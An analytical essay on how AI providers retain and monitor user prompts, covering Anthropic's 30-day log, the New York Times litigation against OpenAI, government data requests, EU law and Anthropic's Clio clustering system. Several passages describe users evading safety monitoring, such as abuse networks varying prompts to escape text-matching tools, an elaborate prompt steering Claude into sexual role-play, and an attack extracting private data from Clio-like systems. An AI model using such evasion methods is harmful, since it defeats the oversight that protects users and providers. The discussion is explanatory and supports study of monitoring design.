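On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its plan to let customers store the monitoring data themselves. Somebody still has to store the history, but Anthropic no longer insists on holding it. Willing's headline, which says Anthropic is dropping its retention requirement, therefore overstates the change. Anthropic also kept the 30-day default for other customers.

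The temporary ZDR exception for eligible customers is harder to reconcile with the August risk report, because for some months Anthropic is going without the history it had called essential. Anthropic limits the risk by choosing which customers are eligible. A large bank is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack, but criminals would like to steal its credentials, and Anthropic had cited stolen credentials as a reason for the rule. The company presumably decided that the business was worth a short gap in the history. That choice is defensible, but it suggests that Anthropic considers the history very useful rather than essential.

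### Objections to the 30-day window

At launch, Anthropic committed to deleting data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and the wording drew complaints at once. In a discussion lebovic started on the forum Hacker News, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the commenter pseudosavant took "almost" to mean that the company could keep data for as long as it wanted. The commenter also pointed out that for a programmer using an AI coding agent, "all traffic" is basically the entire codebase.

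Anthropic answers the worry about "almost" by saying that the exceptions are limited to flagged content and legal duties. It also keeps the text of flagged conversations for no more than two years. So the commenter's reading goes too far, at least for ordinary exceptions, though a legal order could require keeping data longer.

The exception has nevertheless broadened. The help article that lebovic linked to at launch applied it to data that was part of a safety investigation. By July, Anthropic had reworded it to cover data that its automated systems had flagged. An investigation normally involves a person with some reason to look, whereas a flag can be a classifier's mistake. Anthropic still uses the word "investigation" in its list of Covered Models, so a customer reading both pages can't be sure whether a false alarm is enough to extend storage from 30 days to two years. Anthropic could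 resolve this by promising to delete flagged text once a reviewer clears it.

A deeper complaint is that the provider decides what counts as suspicious. In its article, DeepLearning.AI objects that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its criteria for judging activity unsafe, and that customers have no assurance about when Anthropic might change its definition. It argues that customers of an ordinary cloud company expect nobody to look at their data without a warrant, a court order or some other predictable legal process. By that standard, customers lose real protection when a company can open any conversation its own software flags.

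Supporters can reply that publishing exact criteria would teach attackers what to avoid, and that the access log discourages casual reading. The first point is a strong reason to withhold technical details such as thresholds and trigger phrases, but not the general categories of harm, which a provider can publish without helping attackers. The log helps most when someone outside the company can inspect it, but only eligible customers can see records of access to their own data. According to the article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

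Forrester also worried that the government might gain access to 30 days of stored prompts. It noted that the retention window matched a White House executive order's voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government before release. But the executive order covers access to models, not customers' prompts, and a matching number of days is weak evidence of a connection. Prompts are more likely to be obtained through the courts, as the court order against OpenAI showed.

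### What the law requires providers to keep

Few of the legal duties that supporters of retention sometimes cite require a log of everyone's conversations. The clearest duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Under US federal law, a provider that learns of apparent abuse images on its service must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve what it reported for one year. The law does not require the provider to search for them. Finding this material usually doesn't require keeping much data either. Anthropic counted 12,614 reports from hash matching in the first half of 2026, against 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown images and 193 for related offenses such as grooming. Hash matching accounts for about 85% of the total and can finish while the request is in progress. Grooming is different because it unfolds over a conversation.

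Incident-reporting laws require AI providers to notify the authorities, but leave providers to decide what evidence they need. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track, document and report serious incidents since August 2025. None of these laws sets a retention period for ordinary prompts. A company that had deleted everything would struggle to explain what went wrong, but it would only need to have kept the relevant conversations.

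The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general logging duty. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most such systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

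Even then, the Act will not require Anthropic or OpenAI to keep every chat. It requires records that make a system's operation traceable, which need not include the full text of each prompt, and whether it applies depends on what the system is used for. It would probably not cover the law firm's contract tool, but a company selling recruitment software built on Claude would have to keep a log. That company could store the log on its own servers and still have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic.

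### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its abuse detection found violent content. Staff reportedly debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company did not notify anyone outside because it concluded that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan, which its rules then required for a referral.

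In late August 2025, about two months after the ban, OpenAI disclosed that it sent some conversations to human reviewers and might then pass them to the police, as The Stack's *OpenAI Anthropic admissions trigger privacy compliance concerns* reported. Even then, nobody referred the banned account to the police. After the shooting, OpenAI gave the police information about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. It later told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under its revised rules, and that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

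This case does not show that companies should keep logs longer. OpenAI detected the danger, and reviewers read the conversations in June 2025. Eight months later, long after a 30-day log would have expired, the company still had information to hand over. The failure, if it was one, was in the threshold for calling the police. Keeping logs longer would not have changed that threshold, and reviewers could have referred the case in June 2025 even under a shorter limit.

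Retention mattered more afterwards, because OpenAI still held a record that it could use to help the investigation and test its new rules against the old case. It could also have used that record in August 2025 to re-examine accounts it had already banned, which is perhaps the best use of stored flags that the case suggests. These uses require records only of people whom reviewers have already judged dangerous.

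To stop a banned person from opening a second account, a provider has to keep a record of something about the first, such as a phone number, a payment card or a device. It can keep this metadata without keeping the chats.

No one knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A lower threshold for referrals will also send police to people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI can reduce those errors by having reviewers read more of the conversation before they decide, which is a reason to keep the full text of a flagged chat until they have decided.

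## The case against keeping prompts

Keeping the full text of a flagged chat may let a reviewer clear an innocent user, but opponents of retention argue that other people could end up reading it too. Once a company stores a conversation, a litigant or a police force can demand it, a thief can copy it, a stranger can misread it, and the company can find a new use for it. The promises the company made when it collected the text do not bind a judge, and they may not bind whoever buys the company. Opponents conclude that a company can be sure of keeping those promises only if it does not store the text.

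### Who holds this view

Digital-rights groups argued for keeping less user data long before chatbots. In the 2000s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group, was advising online services to log as little as they could. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes how Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, applied similar reasoning to AI. He told the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and campaigners, that what a government can obtain depends on whether the company keeps the data and can link it to a person. Participants also acknowledged that retention helps with safety and accuracy, so the Initiative as a whole does not ask providers to keep nothing.

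Business customers also have contractual reasons to object to prompt retention. The law firm with the contract tool owes its clients confidentiality whatever OpenAI intends, and it cannot guarantee it for text in someone else's logs. When a court order overrode OpenAI's deletion policy in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called the order "a massive competitive disadvantage" for the company, because paying customers might move to a provider whose retention terms were not affected.

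Some companies use not keeping prompts as a selling point. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, promises to keep no logs of chats with its AI assistant, Lumo. It also runs a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Proton VPN received 47 legally binding requests in the first half of 2026, each asking who had connected to a certain server at a certain time. Proton had no connection logs, so it could answer none of them. But a VPN only relays traffic, so its operator has less reason to keep records than a chatbot's operator does.

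### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past conversations to see how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations under its ordinary rules. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the litigation, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had deleted.

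Four months later OpenAI still had not said whether it would, and the judge changed course. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated May 13, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected users as people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the plans for large organizations and universities, were exempt. So were API requests under zero data retention, which left nothing to preserve. If someone deleted a chat about a medical test from a Plus account that June, OpenAI kept it, whereas the same chat on an employer's Enterprise plan would have been erased within 30 days.

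OpenAI appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein kept the preservation duty in force in June, Law360 reported. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement that Wang approved in October, ended the duty as of September 26, 2025.

After the agreement, OpenAI must still preserve the data it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also keep saving new chats from accounts associated with about 90 websites that the publishers named, wherever the user is. Several of those sites have British or Spanish addresses, so the European exemption does not help the people who run them.

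OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025. It probably starts before the May order because chats deleted in April were still within the 30-day deletion period. OpenAI keeps the data in a separate system open only to a small, audited legal and security team, and as of October 2025 it had given none of it to the Times. The known harm is therefore that OpenAI did not keep its promise to delete chats, which millions of people had relied on.

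### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted chats that OpenAI had never deleted. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI offered. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers insisted on all 20 million, and Wang agreed.

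In its objection, OpenAI (2025) called handing over the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" that a US district court had ever ordered. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their works. On that estimate, the sample would contain 200 to 1,200 relevant chats and almost 20 million from people with no connection to the case.

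OpenAI also argued that removing names and contact details does not meaningfully anonymize a conversation, because a chat about someone's immigration status or trading strategy is still private without the name. The company pointed out that Wang had protected the Times's chat logs from ChatExplorer, a tool that used OpenAI's models, and asked why ordinary ChatGPT users deserved less protection. Those users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object.

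Judge Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judge found three safeguards sufficient: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the material. Chats that reproduced no articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. The law did not require the court to choose the least intrusive method.

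Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning would cover any AI service that runs on a provider's computers, since nobody can use one without handing over the prompt. This is weak consent, because a person who types a question to a chatbot has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read it.

The safeguards also weakened during the case. OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI had to produce a version with fewer redactions. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* notes that Anthropic was willing to produce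 five million chats in a separate case brought by music publishers.

By July 2026 the publishers were seeking penalties over the chats that OpenAI no longer had, as *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports. In their motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of logs after the suit began, some of them after the May order, and ask the judge to tell the jury about it. They also claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order. That claim is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, which they signed and which refers to the data tables OpenAI created in response to the order.

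Users had requested many of the disputed deletions. A provider that keeps its privacy promise during a lawsuit risks being accused of destroying evidence, so the safest policy is not to store prompts in the first place.

Neither dispute was specifically about the abuse-monitoring log. The 20 million chats came from ordinary consumer history, which OpenAI stores because users like to go back to it. If OpenAI had abolished its abuse log in 2022, the publishers could have made much the same demand. The case is strong evidence that courts will give litigants access to stored chats, but weaker evidence against keeping a separate 30-day safety log.

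### Demands from governments

OpenAI (2025) says it will give police the text of conversations only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for account details such as a name or payment record. Both kinds of request have grown quickly.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
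| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than its audience grew. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. It reports national security demands separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for that period. These numbers are all tiny compared with its more than a billion weekly users. A typical user's chats are far more likely to reach a stranger through a lawsuit like the Times's than through a warrant.

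The kind of data request police make may matter more than how many they make. Police normally name a suspect and ask for that person's data. In a reverse search, police start with the words and ask who typed them. Abdalla describes a US case in which someone in an anonymous online chat shared their ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer, and the government then used the prompts to try to identify the user. The case involved child safety, and Abdalla considers the request properly limited. But the same method would work on a prompt about getting an abortion or organizing a protest, as long as the provider has kept the text and can link it to an account.

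Prosecutors sometimes pursue lawful speech. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* that the discussion site Reddit fought four grand jury subpoenas in the first half of 2026. The subpoenas concerned posts about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, and Reddit thought the First Amendment protected the users. Reddit chose to resist, but a less stubborn company with the same data might have complied.

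Providers also report users to the authorities without waiting for a request. OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). That is more than the number of police requests for content in the previous six months. In the first half of the year, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, most of which no privacy group would object to.

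Private litigants now seek user data often enough that OpenAI (2026) published a procedure in April for lawyers who want it in civil cases. OpenAI promises to warn the user first where the law allows, but the people in the 20 million sample got no such warning.

### Leaks, insiders and new owners

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat history in plain text and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. It is unknown whether anyone else had found it first. The logs went back only about three weeks, to January 6, so a 30-day deletion rule would not have removed any of them.

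ChatGPT had a smaller leak in March 2023, when a fault in open-source software let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and sometimes the opening message. No attacker was involved, and the leak was possible because the chat histories were stored.

People who are authorized to read stored prompts can still misuse them. OpenAI has used paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. Its terms allowed this, and it does not mean that any contractor misused what they saw. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, is a better example of the risk. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that a Ring employee had watched thousands of videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had given staff far more access than their jobs required. AI providers now restrict and record such access much more tightly than Ring did.

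Well-meaning reviewers can misread what they see. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including searches, messages and location history, and concluded that no crime had taken place. Google still refused to restore the account. Supporters of retention may fairly point out that the stored record cleared the father with the police, but it did so only after an investigator had read through his private data because of one false flag.

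New owners are a less certain danger. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it put the DNA data of about 15 million customers up for sale. The buyer, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, agreed to honor the existing privacy policy, as the head of the FTC had urged, and customers who disliked the sale could delete their data. Keeping the policy in place took a court process, public pressure and a willing buyer.

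### Whether people hold back when they are watched

A store of prompts could do harm by making people afraid to ask, even if nobody ever opened it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence uses Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013 as a natural experiment. The leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a vast scale, and Penney's *Chilling Effects* tested whether people then read less about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia.

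Penney took 48 terrorism-related terms, such as "al-Qaeda" and "Taliban", from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The study compared visits to the matching Wikipedia articles before and after Snowden's leak, over a total of 32 months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* reports that visits fell by 20%.

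Other accounts of the study put the drop at about 30%, and the two numbers probably come from different calculations. The larger comes from an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the lines at the time of the event. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports an immediate drop of over 30% by this method. The 20% figure seems to come from a simpler comparison of traffic before and after. Penney also found that the trend changed after June 2013, which suggests that the effect lasted.

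A general decline in readers' interest in terrorism or Wikipedia is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Penney checked the trend in overall Wikipedia traffic, and The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of a "safer" set of articles, about US security agencies, fell much less.

Some of the drop Penney measured may reflect fading interest in terrorism, which many people had read about after the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier. The Signpost adds that combined desktop and mobile figures go back only to 2015. Penney's counts therefore missed readers who had moved to phones, though this should have affected the comparison articles as well. Earlier researchers had found a much smaller drop, about 5%, in Google searches for sensitive terms. It is credible that surveillance reduced this kind of reading,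 but 30% is a high estimate of the effect.

Penney's findings about Wikipedia may not apply to chatbots, because Wikipedia readers feared a government, while ChatGPT users may think of OpenAI as a service they have chosen. A 2024 study led by Zhiping Zhang, based on interviews with 19 chatbot users, suggests that many people disclose a great deal. The interviewees weighed privacy against usefulness, often misunderstood how the systems handled their data, and shared more because the conversation felt human. These findings count against a large chilling effect today. But users may not yet have had a shock like the Snowden revelations, and a well-publicized case of prompts used against their author could change how people behave.

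### What European law allows

US federal law sets no general limit on how long a company may keep chats. The GDPR does, through its storage limitation principle, which allows a company to keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. The purpose limitation principle requires the company to specify that purpose when it collects the data and bars later uses incompatible with it.

Preventing abuse is a legitimate purpose, and a 30-day log is easy to defend on that basis. Longer periods need better reasons, and Anthropic's seven-year period for safety scores would be harder to justify to a regulator, especially for content flagged by mistake.

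In the summer of 2025, OpenAI preserved Europeans' deleted chats to comply with an American judge's order that expressly overrode privacy laws. It did so even though a foreign court order does not by itself entitle a company to process data under the GDPR. The October agreement exempted European users after more than four months.

The EU's Court of Justice has strictly limited what records governments may require companies to keep. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the court held that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of this kind to fight crime.

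Later rulings allowed exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court accepted blanket retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security. It also accepted retention aimed at particular people or places to fight serious crime. In 2024 it let France require internet providers to keep customers' internet addresses to pursue online piracy, if the providers stored the addresses strictly apart from other data. But in *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that required providers to keep traffic records for only ten weeks and location data for four. It reasoned that even a few weeks of such records can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships.

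These rulings restrict laws that force companies to store data, so they do not directly bind AI companies. They rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a directive about electronic communications. If an EU country required every chatbot provider to keep all prompts for the police, the law would probably fail, because prompts are more revealing than phone records. When Anthropic decides for itself to keep Fable prompts for 30 days, the GDPR applies and the retention rulings are at most an analogy.

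The court has been strict with companies too, on narrower facts. In 2023 it ruled that SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, could not keep records of people's discharge from debt longer than the public insolvency register, which deletes them after six months. SCHUFA had been keeping them for three years. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court held that Meta could not use all the personal data it had collected to target advertising without any limit on time or type of data. Under that reasoning, a provider would struggle to defend keeping everyone's chats indefinitely "for safety", but would have a good defense if it kept them for a month and used them only for that purpose.

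### Do short periods, access logs and narrow purposes answer the objection?

Supporters of limited retention reply that their safeguards already address most of these risks. A 30-day limit does protect a prompt from a warrant that arrives on day 40, and it keeps a thief from taking years of someone's prompts. But US law lets an agency ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency applies for a warrant, and lets it renew the request. Anthropic received seven of these requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. The May 2025 order required the same kind of preservation for nearly every consumer. Both measures worked because the providers still had the text when the demand came.

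A short-lived log can be the easiest one to search. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI holds recent chats in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting them or compressing them for long-term storage. The compressed copies are harder to search, which OpenAI gave as one reason for offering only a sample.

Access logs deter curious employees but don't protect stored prompts from a court order. They may not stop a thief either, if the thief copies the underlying database, as anyone who found DeepSeek's could have done. A company's commitment to use prompts only for a narrow purpose binds no one else, and Anthropic's promise to delete prompts after 30 days has an exception for legal obligations.

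The safeguards reduce the danger, and they protect users better from the provider than from outsiders. The remaining danger depends mainly on the courts, and OpenAI's experience suggests that an American judge will order preservation first and settle the privacy questions afterwards.

Keeping no prompts does not fully protect users, because a government can sometimes order a company to start recording. In 2021, a Swiss order compelled Proton to log the IP address of a French climate activist who used its email service, which Proton did not normally do. But the government would have to choose its target in advance, and it could not obtain everyone else's past prompts.

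### What a provider loses by keeping nothing

Without records, some investigations would stop at the first clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts. It led to a much larger operation built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, with plagiarized academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. A provider without records could have blocked the posts, but it would have had much less evidence linking them to the rest of the operation. It also could not check who had already used a newly discovered jailbreak.

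Deleting prompts also makes appeals harder. If a provider suspends a law firm over a high fraud score and has deleted the prompt, neither side can show what the classifier reacted to. The firm may have its own copy, and a careful business customer under zero data retention should keep one. Few individuals would, and the provider can't easily check that a user's copy is genuine.

Deletion can also protect the provider from the people it has harmed. The publishers suing OpenAI say they cannot show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles because OpenAI destroyed or compressed the evidence. A family that blames a chatbot for a death would have the same problem if the only copy of the conversation had been deleted.

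The hardest downside to estimate is undetected misuse, because a classifier cannot count what it misses. Providers find missed misuse by rechecking old traffic with a better tool, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts. They can't do this under ZDR because the traffic isn't kept.

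## Looking for abuse patterns in grouped summaries

A provider could also check its traffic by having a model read the chats, group them by what people asked for, and show staff only a short description of each group. If requests for rental advertisements that demand a deposit before any viewing went from none to several hundred in a week, the safety team would learn of a new fraud without opening a chat. People who favor this approach think that a safety team mostly needs to know about patterns, and that grouped summaries are enough to reveal them.

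Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The name is short for "Claude insights and observations", though Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. The paper compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched. Anthropic had other motives besides privacy. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than people could review, and some of what they write is distressing to read.

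### How Clio sorts chats

Suppose, for example, that one week's sample includes four kinds of chat about housing. Sixty tenants ask for letters to their landlords about repairs. In ninety chats, forty-five accounts ask for cheerful apartment advertisements, each with a line requiring a deposit before any viewing. Five residents of a small marina ask about a dispute over mooring fees. One man asks how to find out where his former partner now lives.

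Clio first extracts features, called facets, from each chat. A simple program can extract some of them, such as the number of turns. For facets that need judgment, such as what the user wanted, Claude reads the chat and answers a set question in at most two sentences. Anthropic tells Claude to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, but to be specific about anything harmful. A tenant's long complaint about a named landlord becomes something like "The user asked for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler."

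Next, Clio groups the summaries by similarity. A small model turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the standard k-means method divides the summaries among them. It starts with k center points, assigns each summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The ninety advertisements end up together because their summaries are similar, even if no two advertisements share a sentence.

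Clio then drops any group with too few chats or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts as well as chats because one person could otherwise fill a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimum. If it were 20 accounts, Clio would drop the marina residents' group. This would protect them, since anyone who knew the marina might guess who they were. The request from the man looking for his former partner would also be hidden, but for a different reason. K-means puts every summary in some group, so his would probably join the nearest large one, perhaps requests for help tracing old friends, and that group's title would not reflect what he asked.

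For each remaining group, a stronger Claude model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside it to learn what sets the group apart. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a title of no more than ten words, again without private details. The group of advertisements might be titled "Write rental listings that request deposits before viewings".

Claude then rates the privacy of each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A description that named the tenants' landlord would score 2 because it points to a particular organization, and Clio would remove the group.

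Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader headings for neighboring groups, merges duplicate headings, assigns each group to a heading and then rewrites the heading to fit its contents. The rental listings might sit under "Create property advertisements", which might sit under "Write marketing content". The analyst can browse the result as a tree or a map, and color it by language or by how fast each group is growing.

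### Accuracy, privacy and cost

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real chats, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial ones. They had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects, such as financial planning. Clio summarized and grouped the chats without seeing the list of subjects, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

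Sorting chats into 20 broad subjects is much easier than spotting abuse. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think that Claude's reluctance to deal with such material explains some of the drop, and that a few of the subjects overlapped. The harmful subjects were common in this set, with academic cheating alone accounting for 763 chats, or about 4%. A real fraud might account for one chat in many thousands, and neither test measured whether Clio would detect it.

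Staff also compared 200 real chats with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long chats on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones. Staff had to read real chats to check this, which is a small exception to the idea that monitoring can work without anyone reading them.

To test privacy, the researchers had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations at three stages. (Their list of experiments gives a sample of 25,000 for this test, and they don't explain the difference.) About 10% of the raw chats contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% after the first summaries. Almost all the final group descriptions scored 5 for privacy, and the rest scored 4.

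The result depends on the model that did the rating. It correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, the researchers made the bad examples by inserting invented private details into clean descriptions, and these may be easier to spot than details that slip through naturally. Clio also uses this kind of rating to remove revealing groups, so a detail that the rater tends to miss could pass both the filter and the test. *CLIOPATRA (2026)* describes an attempt to extract private information from a system of this design.

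The researchers estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, with $45 of that going to reading the chats. The estimate assumes short chats of about 1,000 tokens, one summary per chat and 2024 prices, and it leaves out the privacy audit. Long coding sessions would cost much more, but a provider could still afford to run Clio often.

### Three uses for safety

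Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse, to watch for surprises at risky moments, and to check its classifiers.

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, describes the clearest case of coordinated abuse, which came in late September 2024. Clio found a large group of chats in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single chat broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network producing spam to push pages up in search results, and removed it. They similarly found accounts that used one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

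Grouping by meaning caught some of these accounts even though they had varied their prompts enough to escape a tool that looks for matching text. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, or how many of the networks Anthropic's other tools would have caught anyway, so the three successes show that the method can work but not how often it does.

Clio is more distinctive when staff don't know in advance what to look for. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of chats in which Claude had used that ability. Staff used the results to adjust their safety measures and to act against some accounts. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out every sampled chat that related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and then grouped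 those chats. Many of the groups were harmless, such as questions about how the political system works. Staff looked further into others and removed some accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

To check the classifiers, the researchers took 500,000 chats and had Claude score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each group's average score with the share of its chats that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). The disagreements were more useful:

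- The classifiers flagged too much in groups about résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.
- They flagged too little in translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged only 60% of chats.

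This comparison used Claude's score as the correct answer, although that score is also a model's estimate. In a separate test, Claude's scores correlated well with human rankings (0.84). Groups where the two measures disagree are therefore a good place to start looking, but a person still has to decide which measure is wrong.

This third use is arguably the most private, because engineers adjusting a classifier need to know that it flags résumés, but not whose résumés they are.

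### From a group to an account

Bans apply to individual accounts, so in the first two uses Anthropic had to trace a group's description back to the people behind it. For this, it runs what its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls "a different version of Clio", whose results can lead back to individual accounts.

Clio's research version has four layers of privacy protection, and Tamkin and colleagues explain that the safety version drops two of them. It keeps small groups and groups whose descriptions contain private details. They mention no change to the other two layers, the instructions to leave private details out of the chat summaries and the group descriptions. Those instructions protect users much less once a reader can trace a summary to an account, because the reader no longer needs a name to identify the user.

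Anthropic relies on access controls in place of the missing layers. Clio processes the raw chats in a restricted environment that only a small number of authorized people can access, and other staff see only Clio's output. The technical appendix describes a feature called "traces", which lets employees with an authorized need, such as members of the Trust and Safety team, open representative chats from a group. When a group looks suspicious, designated members of that team review it and can read the flagged conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on Clio's output alone.

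In the rental advertisement example, an authorized investigator would see the group, find the 45 accounts and read some of their chats. Some accounts might belong to honest but careless landlords. The investigator can tell them from the fraudsters only by reading the chats, which is the reason supporters of retention give for keeping the text.

In enforcement, staff do read individual chats, but they read far fewer people's chats because they begin with a suspicious pattern instead of a random sample. That is a substantial gain for privacy, and it depends on Anthropic using the safety version only for safety. The first step of the election run selected everyone in the sample who had talked about politics, and a safety run can link its results to accounts. Anthropic was looking for campaign abuse, but a government could want the same list for other reasons. Tamkin and colleagues recognize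 that such a tool could threaten civil liberties, and they name access controls, limits on what Clio collects, and retention rules as protections. Clio also doesn't support analysis by geography, but Anthropic could change any of these restrictions.

### Similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Other large providers also study chats in bulk, but their published systems measure how people use AI and are poorly suited to finding abuse.

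OpenAI publishes Signals, a set of statistics on ChatGPT, and its *Download data and methodology* explains how the company produced the figures for July 2024 to December 2025. A model scrubbed personal details from each message, OpenAI separated the message from its account, and another model assigned it labels from a fixed list, many of them types of work. OpenAI then added random noise to the totals to hide any one person's contribution. It left out business accounts, users who had opted out of training, and everyone it had banned, which removed many of the people a safety team would want to study. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, extends the figures to September.

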